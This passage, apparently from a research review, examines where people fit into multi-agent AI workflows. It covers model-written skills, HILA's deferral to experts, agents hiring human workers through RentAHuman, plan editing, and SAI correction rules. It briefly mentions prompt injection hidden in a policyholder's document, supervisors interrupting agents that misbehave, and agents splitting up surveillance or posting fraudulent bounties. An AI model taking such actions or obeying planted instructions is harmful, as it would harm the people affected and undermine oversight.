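The insurer would have little reason to pay $6,000 for a procedure if a model could write an equally good one in a few minutes. Li and colleagues tested this with three of their combinations. One session of the model wrote skills for a task without solving it, and a fresh session attempted the task with only those skills. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, while the curated skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points on the same combinations.

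Poor content explains only part of that result. Li and colleagues read twelve of the agents' records and found many cases in which the second session never opened the generated skills, and one in which writing the skill left no time to solve the task. Some of the skills that agents opened were wrong. In one, the model stated that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and the agent reported a mass that was off by a factor of about a thousand (the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept that interpretation too). *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, describes an earlier edition of the benchmark in which the loss was only 1.3 points, and calls for independent replication.

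Other groups have since found that unrevised model-written skills make little difference. *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. With GPT-5.5, agents solved 88 tasks without a skill and 90 with one that the model had written before trying the task. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark built around skills, self-created skills did modestly better than no skills but worse than human-written ones.

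Model-written skills can work better when a model tests and revises them. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, a second agent checked which instructions the first had followed, looked for the cause of the failure and rewrote the skill. After at most five revisions, GPT-5.5 solved 143 tasks instead of 90. Each skill was revised and tested on the same task until the task was solved or the revisions ran out, so some of the increase may come from having up to six attempts. The experiment did not compare these skills with human-written ones.

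*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did make that comparison, on 83 of the SkillsBench tasks with the newer GPT-6 Luna. Its system runs a task, diagnoses the failures, drafts one or two new versions of the skill and has a separate agent review them, with up to four drafts per skill. The system uses the same method to improve its own instructions for revising skills.

| Skills given to the agent | Pass rate |
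|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the model in one go | 42.9% |
| Curated by people | 56.4% |
| Revised by the system of Tao and colleagues | 60.7% |

The machine-revised skills scored higher than the curated skills overall but much lower in some fields. They scored 51.4% against 68.6% in cybersecurity, and 26.7% against 37.8% in finance. *SkillAlchemy* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its generated skills scored 1.5 points higher than human-curated ones in aggregate, but on media tasks they covered the general procedure and often missed the specific steps and settings needed where failures were likely, which are the details an experienced practitioner is most likely to know.

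The comparison isn't quite even, because the contributors to SkillsBench wrote or found their skills independently of its tasks, while the system revised its own skills in response to automatic scores. A person who could see how the agents failed might also improve her skill, but she would cost much more than the system. Tao and colleagues report that it used an average of 8.7 million input tokens and 66,000 output tokens per skill, which would cost about $9 at assumed prices of $1 and $10 per million.

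The $9 does not include the cost of setting up a way to score the results. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only where software can do this reliably. Before the insurer could use the method, someone would have to establish the correct payout on a set of claims. If the adjuster checked 200 old claims at 15 minutes each, her time would cost $7,500, more than paying her to write the procedure. But the insurer could reuse the checked claims to test later versions and to notice when a procedure has gone out of date, so paying her to check claims may still be the better purchase.

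Models can also draw on knowledge that people have already published. *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026) describes a system that turns human-made resources into skills. The system raised agents' average score from 45.0% to 56.8% across seven fields. This approach removes most of the writing, but it requires that someone has recorded the method, and the insurer's rule on slow leaks may be known only to the adjuster. For now, the evidence supports having a model draft and revise procedures wherever correct answers are available for testing, and paying experts for unrecorded rules and for those answers.

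### HILA: learning when to ask and keeping the answer

An expert can't write down everything in advance, so some questions will still come up during a run. *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICLR, introduces HILA (Human-In-the-Loop Multi-Agent Collaboration), a system that trains agents to decide when to ask a human and then trains them on the answers.

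In the standard setup, three agents work on the same question for three rounds. Each agent sees the question, its own latest solution, the other agents' solutions and simple signals, such as whether the group agrees. It then chooses one of three actions. EVAL adopts another agent's solution, CREATE writes a new one, and DEFER asks the expert and adopts the answer.

During training, an action earns 1 if the resulting answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, minus a penalty:

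reward = correctness − penalty

EVAL has no penalty, CREATE has a small one and DEFER has a larger one. Yang and colleagues tried penalties from 0.05 to 0.2 for CREATE and from 0.1 to 0.5 for DEFER. The DEFER penalty represents the cost in the break-even rule. If a correct answer is worth $500, a penalty of 0.3 corresponds to $150, or an hour of the adjuster's time. Her 15-minute answer would correspond to a penalty of 0.075 plus the cost of the wait.

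The inner loop teaches the agents which action to choose, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares the rewards of different actions in the same situation. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 for CREATE and 0.3 for DEFER, the other agents are wrong, and both a new solution and the expert would be right. The rewards are then 0 for EVAL, 0.9 for CREATE and 0.7 for DEFER, with a mean of 0.53. Training makes actions above the mean more likely and those below it less likely, in proportion to their distance from it, so CREATE (+0.37) is reinforced more than DEFER (+0.17), and EVAL (−0.53) is discouraged. If the new solution would also be wrong, the rewards become 0, −0.1 and 0.7, and only DEFER is above the mean of 0.2, by 0.5. The agents thus learn to ask the expert when they would otherwise fail. Two further terms keep the model close to its starting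 behaviour and stop it from settling on one action too early.

The outer loop teaches the model what the expert knows. Whenever an agent defers, the system stores the question with the expert's reasoning and answer, and fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to reproduce that text. The full training objective adds the two together:

total loss = inner-loop loss + λ × fine-tuning loss

The second term applies only after a DEFER, and λ sets its weight. In effect, the outer loop means that paying for one answer can also improve later ones. Yang and colleagues used about 2,000 such examples. If the adjuster wrote that many at 15 minutes each, the examples would cost $75,000. Even at a saving of $10 a claim, it would take 7,500 claims to recover that cost.

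In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, stood in for the human expert, and the agents ran on Llama 3 8B, a weaker model from Meta. Yang and colleagues compared HILA with single-agent methods, such as voting among several attempts, and with multi-agent methods, such as debate. The table gives scores in percent and includes the best competing method for each test. The deferral rate is the share of the agents' decisions that were DEFER, measured before any training and after both loops.

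| Test | Best competitor | HILA | Deferral rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 84.9 | 89.9 | 29% → 17% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 20.5 | 35.8 | 24% → 12% |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 5.8 | 9.4 | not given |
| HumanEval (programming) | 62.2 | 72.2 | not given |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.9 | 73.6 | 19% → 5% |

Most of HILA's lead in mathematics comes from access to a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, which the competing methods could not consult. Before any training, HILA already scored 88.2% on GSM8K and 33.3% on AMC. Training mattered more on MMLU, where the untrained system scored 68.3%, below the best competitor. The inner loop alone cut deferrals by three or four points and barely changed accuracy on the mathematics tests. Adding the outer loop cut deferrals by more. The trained Llama model also improved when working alone, from 72.8% to 82.1%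 on GSM8K, which supports the claim that it retained some of what the expert supplied.

Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller study with 20 PhD students as the experts. The students answered the questions in advance, and the system looked up their answers when needed. The study used all the AMC questions and a selection from the other two tests, chosen to include many cases where the agents disagreed or agreed on a wrong answer.

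| Arrangement | GSM8K | AMC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 88.3 | 46.7 | 87.3 |
| HILA, with GPT-4o as expert | 77.3 | 33.3 | 67.3 |
| Students alone | 95.0 | 97.5 | 88.0 |
| HILA, with students as experts | 78.7 | 61.7 | 75.3 |
| HILA given a student's full solution at the start, with GPT-4o as expert | 90.7 | 65.8 | 86.7 |

The students were much better experts than GPT-4o on AMC, but on every test the expert alone beat the system that consulted it. With GPT-4o as the expert, there is little reason to use the weaker agents, because asking GPT-4o every question costs almost nothing. Using them makes more sense when the expert is a person, whose time is expensive, but the loss of accuracy is large. An expert's correct answer is less useful if the agents can later replace it with their own. Even when the agents began with a student's full solution, including the final answer,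 they got about a third of the AMC questions wrong.

The deferral rates also understate how often the expert has work to do. With three agents and three rounds, a question can involve nine decisions, so a 5% rate could mean 0.45 requests per question. If each request needed a separate 15-minute answer from the adjuster, the insurer would pay about $17 a claim, more than twice the $8 it pays for a review. Using one answer for several agents would lower that cost. The students answered in advance, so the study can't show how long a live system would have waited for them, and a long enough wait could make asking not worthwhile.

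## When should a person carry out a subtask?

Some steps need a person in the agent role, who carries out the subtask instead of answering an agent's question and leaving the rest of the work to the agents. For example, no adjuster or other expert can tell whether the joists above a kitchen ceiling are wet until somebody measures them.

### Why the planner would choose a person

The clearest reason to use a person is that the subtask requires physical presence, such as lifting a floorboard to press a damp meter against a joist. A person may also be needed for legal reasons. A structural engineer can sign a certificate that a house is safe to enter and be held liable if she is wrong, but an agent can't, however capable it is, because it is not a legal person. A person can also keep a password from the agents. If an employee logs in to a bank's website and downloads a statement, the agents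 can use the statement without having her credentials. Finally, the agents may lack a skill, such as calming a distressed policyholder on the phone. The insurer should test for that skill again whenever it changes models, because a better model may have it.

In *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a planner splits a task into smaller and smaller steps and decides at each one whether the AI or the person should act. The system describes each person by capabilities (such as judgement and action in the physical world), information (such as expertise and personal preferences) and authority (what the person may permit). Only a call for capabilities puts the person in the agent role, since a call for information matches the expert role and a call for authority matches the judge role.

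### From assignment to result

The planner first writes a specification for measuring the joists, including the address, deadline, price and required result. "Inspect the ceiling" is too vague, because the surveyor might return a photograph of the stain. "Measure the moisture of each exposed joist at three points and list the joists that need replacing" produces numbers that the damage-estimating agent can use to price the damage. A person tends to guess when a required detail is missing, whereas a software tool usually returns an error.

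The planner then looks for a qualified surveyor near the house. Tang and colleagues point out that people, unlike ordinary tools, respond at varying speeds and may refuse or negotiate. The system therefore needs the surveyor's agreement and another surveyor to ask if she doesn't accept.

Before it stops, the system saves the claim's finished steps and their results, the open question, and the next step. Otherwise a program would have to keep running for two days, and a restart could lose the claim.

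Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, shows how a workflow can wait for a person. The `waitForApproval()` function can pause a workflow for months or longer without keeping an agent running. In the guide's example, the workflow validates an expense claim and then pauses until someone approves it. It schedules a reminder after four hours and an escalation to a manager after 24, each sent only if the workflow is still waiting. When the answer arrives, the workflow processes the expense it had already validated. If no answer arrives within seven days, it reports an error and stops. The example concerns approval, but the reply can carry extra data, so a surveyor could return measurements the same way.

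Software can check that the surveyor's report covers every joist and that the photographs come from the right address, but not whether she held the meter correctly. To find out how often the measurements are wrong, the insurer could send a second surveyor to a random sample of houses. At 30 visits a day and $80 a visit, repeating one visit in 20 would cost $120 a day.

The saved state may be out of date by the time the workflow resumes. The policyholder may have withdrawn the claim, or the adjuster may have changed the price table, so the planner should reread the claim and the table before it pays. If the deadline passes with no report, it can send another surveyor or pass the claim to an employee. It must also cancel the first assignment, or two surveyors may send invoices and a late report could trigger a second payment.

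### A person in the execution graph

*From Intent to Execution* (Athrey, Pishehvar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically builds an execution graph, which shows the steps of a task as nodes and the order in which they can run. After a planner sets the subtasks, a recommender searches a registry for agents that suit each one. The system can keep several candidates per subtask, so it can switch to another if one is unavailable.

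The design also allows human nodes in the graph that let a supervisor interrupt the agents when they misbehave. Athrey and colleagues do not test these nodes, and the people in them intervene in the work rather than carry out a subtask. But a site visit could also be a node, followed by the repair estimate and the payment.

The recommender would need different rules for choosing people. In a restaurant-booking example, Athrey and colleagues compare agents by cost, speed and accuracy. The most expensive agent costs 50 cents and the slowest takes half a second. A surveyor who costs $80 and takes 48 hours would always lose to such agents on cost or speed, so the insurer has to require on-site measurement rather than weigh it as one factor among several.

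The recommender could also call a surveyor when no visit is needed. In a test with 199 tools, the recommender ranked a correct tool first for about 73% of queries when GPT-4o reordered the candidates. An unnecessary site visit wastes $80 and two days, while a wrong choice of software may waste a few cents. Athrey and colleagues add a critique agent that reviews the recommender's choices against the whole plan. This check is easiest to justify before the system hires a person.

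### RentAHuman: agents that hire strangers

The insurer already knows its surveyors, but RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets an agent hire people its owner has never met. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) explains the process. A developer connects an agent through a programming interface or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to tools. The agent searches for people by location and hourly rate, then messages one of them or posts a "bounty", a paid task that people apply for. The worker usually sends a time-stamped or geotagged photograph as proof that the job is done. The platform holds the payment until the agent accepts the proof.

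RentAHuman's most prominent figures are counts of registrations. Its founder claimed 10,000 users within 48 hours, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. In *RentAHuman*, a profile of the company by the start-up investor Y Combinator, he claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. The company's home page has since reported more than 787,000 profiles.

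The home page doesn't give the number of active workers, but outside checks suggest that it is much smaller than the number registered. Landes reported in *Rent-a-Human* that in the first days, when the site claimed more than 70,000 registered people, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. Only 13% of users had connected the digital wallet they needed to get paid. Some people who sign up can't work at all. The lawyer who wrote JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* registered from Iran and learned that the site offered no bounties there.

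Completed jobs are even rarer. Becher cites a co-founder's figure of about 5,500 completed jobs by March, when the site had more than 590,000 registered workers. That is fewer than one job per 100 workers. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) made an independent count for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* by downloading all 303 public bounties on 20 February. The platform listed 37 as completed, but 35 of those showed no hired worker. One of the researchers applied for a bounty, followed an Instagram page as instructed and sent a screenshot, but was never accepted or paid.

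The 303 bounties offered places for 12,049 workers. Mehta and Deshkumar count 295 filled places, or 2.4%, although another table in their paper gives 0.8%. The home page listed 12,049 as the total number of bounties, so the company was apparently counting places instead of tasks. The 11,300 active bounties that Becher reports for March may be inflated in the same way.

It is also unclear how often agents do the hiring. Only 32.7% of the bounties came through MCP or the API, and a person could have been behind some of those. Agents may have posted some of the rest through automated browsers. Workers could do 91.7% of the tasks remotely, although the platform advertises physical presence. Landes describes one task that did require presence, a $40 job to collect a package from a San Francisco post office. It drew 30 applicants but was still not done after two days. For an insurer with a 48-hour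 deadline, that delay matters more than the number of profiles.

#### Verification, liability and labour law

A geotagged photograph shows that somebody was outside the house, but it doesn't show that she can use a damp meter. According to Becher, RentAHuman sells verified accounts for $9.99 a month, but a verified account doesn't replace a surveyor's qualification. Workers also have trouble checking who is hiring them. The platform labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including everyone who posted through MCP or the API.

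A person's legal identity is as useful to a fraudster as to an honest planner. Mehta and Deshkumar found bounties for opening email accounts in bulk and for impersonating someone in job interviews. Their seven simple screening rules flagged 52 of the 303 bounties, only one of them wrongly. The platform had no such screening, and the rules would miss a fraudster who worded the request more carefully.

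The JURIST commentary raises the question of who is liable if a worker isn't paid. An agent cannot be a party to a contract, so the worker's contract must be with the agent's developer, the account's owner or the platform, and the law does not yet settle which. Responsibility for crimes is harder to trace, because an agent could divide the surveillance of one person into harmless-looking errands for several workers, none of whom would know the purpose.

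Exact instructions make the result of a task easy to check, but according to the commentary, the more exactly software dictates a task, the stronger the legal case that the worker is an employee. Courts disagree about workers' status. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage, while an appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers. An insurer that hires surveyors directly knows who the contracting party is, but it still has to settle their employment status.

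### Do people and agents do better work together?

In most experiments on shared work, the person sits at a screen and works alongside the agent. These experiments can show whether the work improves, but not how a two-day wait for the person would affect it.

In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel et al., 2024), 99 real people worked with a GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions. Each session involved planning a trip, writing a research paper's related-work section or analysing a table of data. Both sides could edit a shared workspace and send messages at any time. Users preferred the joint result to a lone agent's in 86% of travel sessions, 66% of writing sessions and 74% of data sessions. The lone agent saw only the initial request, so part of the advantage comes from what people added later. Only 21–32% of users' actions were direct work in the workspace. Most of the rest were messages, so users acted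 as advisers much of the time.

The same study includes a simulated version in which GPT-4o plays the person. The GPT-4o agent finished 87.3% of travel plans alone, but only 73.5% with the simulated partner before the 30-step limit. Finished plans scored 0.591 out of 1 alone and 0.667 with the partner, but if unfinished plans count as zero, the averages are 0.52 alone and 0.49 with the partner. All the sessions with real people ended in a finished product, because the participants kept the work going until it was done. Simulated partners, which *HAS-Bench* also uses, may therefore understate what people contribute.

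Tang and colleagues tested 32 people, half on travel planning and half on story writing. Each person worked once with an agent that could call on them and once with an ordinary assistant that they had to direct. Accuracy in travel planning was 86.7% with the agent and 72.7% with the assistant. The agent mostly asked about preferences and choices, which only the user could know. The result supports letting an agent decide when to ask, but it is weaker evidence on whether to hand a person a whole subtask, such as a survey. The participants were also present throughout each 15-minute session, so the agent never had to wait long for a reply.

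The best case for having a person supply a skill that the AI lacks comes from programming. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave difficult tasks to 45 experienced programmers. AI alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, the programmers alone solved 18.89%, and the two together solved 31.11%. Luo and colleagues kept only the types of task that the models of the time almost never solved, so AI was bound to score low. The experiment therefore shows how much people can add when a model is stuck, but it doesn't measure how often models get stuck. Newer models may solve some of these tasks unaided.

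Collaboration between people and AI does not always improve the work. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers. On average, people working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone (standard deviations are the usual unit for comparing results from different tests). But in the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Results varied widely between experiments, and AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data with only limited human checks.

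Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different subtasks. This is a correlation across studies, and those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. It is still a reason to have the surveyor do all of the damp measurement and the agents do all of the price calculation, rather than have both work on each.

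### What do 30 site visits a day cost?

If the insurer orders 30 site visits a day at $80 each, it pays the surveyors $2,400. Each visit also delays a claim by 48 hours, and each hour of delay costs $1, which adds 30 × $48 = $1,440. The total is $3,840 a day, or $128 a visit. Because each claim waits two days, about 60 claims are waiting at any moment.

The visits cost $3.84 per claim when spread over all 1,000 daily claims, less than half the $8 that the insurer pays to review a claim. But each visit helps only one claim, so the expected saving on that claim has to cover the full $128. If an error costs $500 and the surveyor is always right, a visit saves money only when the agents would otherwise get more than 25.6% of such claims wrong. At the ordinary error rate of 4%, a visit would prevent an average of $20 in losses, leaving the insurer $108 worse off. If the possible error is putting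 a new ceiling under rotten joists, at a loss of $5,000, the break-even rate drops to about 2.6%. The trigger for a visit should therefore combine the agents' uncertainty with the amount at stake.

An unclear brief raises the cost. If three of the 30 visits have to be repeated because of it, the insurer pays another $384 a day.

Other work can continue during the wait, but some of it is better done first.

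| Subtask | When it can run |
|---|---|
| Check that the policy covers the damage | Before the visit, because the answer may make it unnecessary |
| Read the invoice and look for signs of fraud | During the wait |
| Ask the plumber for an itemised bill | During the wait |
| Pay for damage that nobody disputes | During the wait, if the policy allows part payments |
| Estimate the ceiling repair | After the visit |
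| Make the final payment | After the estimate |

Suppose the policy check takes ten minutes and 5% of these claims turn out to have no cover. Ordering the visit before the check saves 17 cents per claim in delay costs but wastes an average of $4 per claim on surveyors, unless the insurer can cancel the visit for free.

Running the agents' work in parallel with the visit saves just as little, because the agents take minutes and the surveyor takes days. Overlapping the visit with other slow steps saves more. If the plumber takes 24 hours to send an itemised bill, the claim waits 72 hours when the bill is requested after the visit, but only 48 when both are requested at once. That saves $24 a claim, or $720 a day if all 30 claims need a bill. By the same arithmetic, a surveyor who could come within 24 hours would be worth up to $104 a visit instead of $80.

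## Does advising the planner improve the result?

If the planner orders a site visit before it checks the policy, the insurer wastes an average of $4 a claim on surveyors. A team leader who reads the plan can fix this with one sentence before anybody visits the house. But in experiments, people who advise a planner often miss faults, sometimes spoil a correct plan, and can't rely on the planner to do what they meant.

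### What the adviser sees and changes

The simplest plan is a numbered list. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that shows the user such a list. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. The user can rewrite a step, type a comment or ask for a new plan, and the planner keeps revising until she accepts. The agents don't start work until then, so she is a judge as well as an adviser.

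Unlike a list, an execution graph shows which steps in a plan depend on one another. An arrow runs from one subtask to another when the second needs the first's output. In the burst-pipe claim, "check the policy" and "estimate the repair" each have an arrow to "work out the payment" but none between them, so they can run at the same time. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a prototype that displays a graph like this next to a chat window. Each node is a card showing the task, the agent, the inputs and outputs and, once the step has run, a record of what the agent did.

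An adviser using AMBIPOM can comment on the whole plan, and the planner then rewrites all of it. She can also select a few nodes and comment only on those, which leaves the rest unchanged. Or she can edit the graph without a language model by adding, deleting or rewording nodes and redrawing arrows. For larger changes, she can ask the model to merge several nodes into one or split one into several.

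Cocoa (Feng, Pu et al., 2024), a system for scientific researchers, puts the plan inside the researcher's document. She can edit it like any other list and assign each step to the agent or to herself. If she changes a step so much that the later steps no longer make sense, the system replaces them.

### How a correction gets misread or lost

In the planner's draft for the house with the collapsed roof, the document agent checks the policy while a roofing firm prepares a paid estimate. The team leader's comment says to check the flood exclusion before getting the estimate. The planner should add the flood check and draw an arrow from it to the estimate, so that the estimate starts only after the check is done.

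The planner might instead add the check but run it alongside the estimate, because AMBIPOM tells its planner to draw an arrow only where one step uses another's output, and a roofer can price a roof without the policy. The planner would then have followed "check the flood exclusion" but missed the word "before". The team leader can fix this by making "cover confirmed" an input to the estimate, which gives the planner a reason to draw the arrow.

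The correction can still disappear later. Suppose she selects the check and the estimate together and asks the planner to price the roof and the interior separately. When a user comments on selected nodes, AMBIPOM sends the planner only those nodes and their connections to the rest of the plan. It leaves out the conversation because irrelevant details can lead the model to break the required format. The planner therefore receives the arrow without the earlier comment that explains it, and may drop the arrow. The system tries to preserve connections that cross the edge of a selection, as this arrow would have if she had selected only the estimate.

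Magentic-UI has a similar gap. When a step fails, its published algorithm writes a new plan from the task, the steps up to the current one and a progress record. These inputs don't include changes the user made to later steps, so the new plan can omit them. The user has to approve the new plan and may notice that her changes are missing.

### Plan-Then-Execute: 248 people and six errands

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people, recruited online, to complete six everyday errands with an agent. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model. It wrote a plan, then turned each main step into one action. The errands were simulated, so no real money moved. Three errands began with a flawed plan and three with a correct one.

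The participants were in four groups of about 60. One group edited the plans, one supervised the execution, one did both and one did neither. Supervisors could approve each action, send feedback on it or specify a different one. The researchers scored the plans from 1 to 5 and checked whether each errand ended correctly.

| Errand | Plan score before editing | Plan score after editing | Correct: no involvement | Correct: editing only | Correct: supervision only | Correct: both |
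|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Change an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

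Editing improved only the currency plan. That plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent performs one action per step, so it always skipped one of them. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, but few did. Most didn't recognize which plans were flawed. For the TV repair, no more than 10% of any group correctly judged whether the plan would work.

On average, participants' edits made all three correct plans worse. The plan for the alarm task worsened most, and its success rate fell significantly. Participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Some deleted steps may have looked redundant but contained details the agent needed, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

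The trip to Japan failed for a different reason. Its plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request, and nobody could have seen that in the plan. People who watched the execution could catch the mistake, and success rose from 6% to 23%. Across all the errands, 235 of 717 attempts with a top-rated plan still ended with the wrong result, mostly because the agent filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action.

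Editing also increased the editors' reported mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and lowered their reported confidence in the plan. On average, the group that did both jobs got only two percentage points more errands right than the group that did neither, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

The experiment probably understates what a good adviser can do. The participants had only a short tutorial, and the flaw in the currency plan broke one of the system's formatting rules, which an experienced team leader might never have to think about. But the experiment also used an older model, which makes advice look more useful than it would be with a newer planner, because newer planners leave an adviser less to fix. He, Kim and colleagues had three models write 200 plans each. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the system couldn't read, GPT-4o-mini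 produced 28 faulty ones, and GPT-5-mini produced five.

### AMBIPOM: which feedback people chose

He, Kim and colleagues tested AMBIPOM with 13 people from one industrial research lab, most of whom used LLMs constantly. Each participant answered eight questions that needed several agents, such as how far apart two basketball players were born. Each question came with a plan that could contain errors, and the participant had to correct the plan and produce the answer. For four questions, participants used a basic version that let them comment on the whole plan and make simple edits. For the other four, they could also comment on selected nodes and use the merge and split functions.

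The extra functions didn't improve the results. Participants answered 71.2% of questions correctly with the basic version and 63.5% with the full one, a difference of four answers out of 52. They found the merge and split functions less tiring than making the same changes by hand. With so few participants, the study is stronger evidence of how they worked than of which version is better.

Of the 178 written comments, 169 told the planner what to do, such as splitting a node or using another node's output. The other nine described a problem and left the solution to the planner. The study therefore gives little evidence on how well a planner handles a comment like "the estimate comes too early."

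No participant used only one type of feedback. They typically made a large change with a comment and then fixed details by hand. To change the plan's structure, seven of the 13 preferred to have the model merge or split nodes, and none preferred manual editing. Participants valued manual edits for small changes because they knew exactly what would happen. Several distrusted comments on the whole plan, which one participant compared to "rolling a dice".

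### How the model responded to feedback

A separate benchmark suggests that this distrust was partly misplaced. He, Kim and colleagues took 200 correct plans, broke them in 1,150 ways and generated a comment describing each repair, so the feedback did not come from real users. When the planner rewrote a whole plan, it left on average at least 97% of the unrelated nodes unchanged for every type of repair.

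For the arithmetic questions, they also ran the repaired plans and checked the answers. The table gives the share of correct answers, counting only the revisions the system could apply. In the last column, the model produced a list of individual edits instead of a new plan.

| Repair needed | Comment on whole plan | Comment on selected nodes | Selected nodes, with whole plan visible | List of edits |
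|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a step | 86% | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Change the agent | 86% | 80% | 72% | 86% |
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% | 38% | 27% |
| Merge two consecutive steps | 86% | 86% | 90% | 37% |
| Merge two parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% | 17% |

Commenting on selected nodes works well for rewording a step but badly for adding one, because a new step usually needs connections to parts of the plan that the model isn't shown. The flood-exclusion check is a missing step, so by these figures the team leader should comment on the whole plan and then check the arrows.

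Real faults were harder to repair than planted ones. He, Kim and colleagues took the 51 faulty plans that GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced and had a newer model, GPT-5.4, play the adviser. Of the 51 repaired plans, 20 led to a correct answer when the adviser commented on the whole plan, but only one did when it commented on selected nodes. Many of these plans had several connected faults, which the simulated adviser had to find before it could describe a repair.

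### Turning a correction into a lasting rule

A planner can understand a correction and still follow it less over time. Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structured Authority Injection* that a comment in a conversation loses influence as new messages and results accumulate after it. Their protocol, SAI, stores each correction as a rule outside the conversation and puts all current rules at the start of every prompt to the planner.

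The person submits a correction as a form with fixed fields, and the software rejects a form that lacks a required field or contains an invalid value. There are three types of rule:

| Type | What it does | Example for the insurer | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | States a limit that the planner doesn't know about | Order no roof estimate until the flood check is complete | When the person lifts it or the job is finished |
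| Priority | Makes a task or a type of task more urgent | Treat homes without a roof as urgent | When the task or type of task is finished |
| Strategy | Sets a general approach for a time | Use local roofers for the next 20 planning rounds | After a set number of rounds, or at the end of the mission |

If two rules conflict, constraints outrank priorities, and priorities outrank strategies. A newer rule replaces an older one of the same type on the same subject. The planner can read the rules but can't add, change or delete them, so a malicious instruction hidden in a policyholder's document could not remove the flood check from the list.

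The form prevents some misreadings, because the person has to state what the rule applies to and how long it lasts. But the software checks only whether the form is valid, so it accepts mistaken rules, which then persist. The planner can also ignore the rules, because it receives them only as text in a prompt.

Tran and colleagues tested SAI on nine models in eight simulated scenarios in which a planner assigns tasks to robots. In one, an important task was in a sealed room that no robot could reach. In another, six robots had to share a narrow corridor. The researchers ran each model five times per scenario with a suitable rule in place from the start and five times without one.

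Adding a rule raised the success rate in 18 of the paper's 71 comparisons, lowered it in 13 and made no difference in 40. The paper excludes one further case, in which DeepSeek-R1 reached its output limit before assigning any task. Rules helped most when they supplied a fact the planner lacked. In the sealed-room scenario, three models went from 0% to 75% success after receiving a rule against assigning the task. In the corridor scenario, where the rule limited how many robots could work at once, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 100% to 57%. The paper's largest token saving, 38%, is hard to count as a gain because it comes from the same model in that scenario.

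The test doesn't show whether a typed rule lasts longer than the same correction in plain language, which is SAI's main claim, because the planners in the comparison group received no correction at all. No person took part, and the rules were correct and in place before planning began. The insurer would have to compare typed rules with plain-language corrections itself, using the model it intends to use, because neither a model's size nor its maker predicted whether SAI would help.

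### Magentic-UI and Cocoa: real or simulated advisers?

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI with both kinds of adviser. They ran simulated users on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and work with files, and held qualitative sessions with real people. They also ran the system on four benchmarks with nobody involved, and it matched its fully autonomous predecessor on two. Those scores show that adding the plan editor did no harm, but they don't measure what advice adds. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied how twelve employees of a large technology company verified the agent's work when they used Magentic-UI on three tasks.

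In the Cocoa study, Feng, Pu and colleagues had 16 researchers work on open questions from their own projects, once with Cocoa and once with a chat assistant that used the same GPT-4o agent and search tools. The participants found Cocoa easier to steer and no harder to use. Another seven researchers used Cocoa for a week and valued being able to divide the steps between themselves and the agent.

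These findings are based on what participants reported, and a plan that is easy to steer can still lead to a wrong answer. The chat assistant had no editable plan, whereas Cocoa's users could edit the plan, do steps themselves and correct results along the way. The study therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from advising the planner.

### Three cents or three dollars a claim

At the insurer, the cost of advice per claim depends mainly on how many claims share a plan. If the team leader, at $60 an hour, spends 30 minutes on a plan that the system reuses for 1,000 claims, her advice costs 3 cents a claim. If each claim has its own plan and she spends three minutes on each, her advice costs $3 a claim. At 1,000 claims a day, that is 50 hours of work and $3,000 a day, not counting the cost of waiting. Three minutes may also be too little, since AMBIPOM's participants needed about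 eight minutes to correct a plan and get an answer from it, which would cost $8 a claim.

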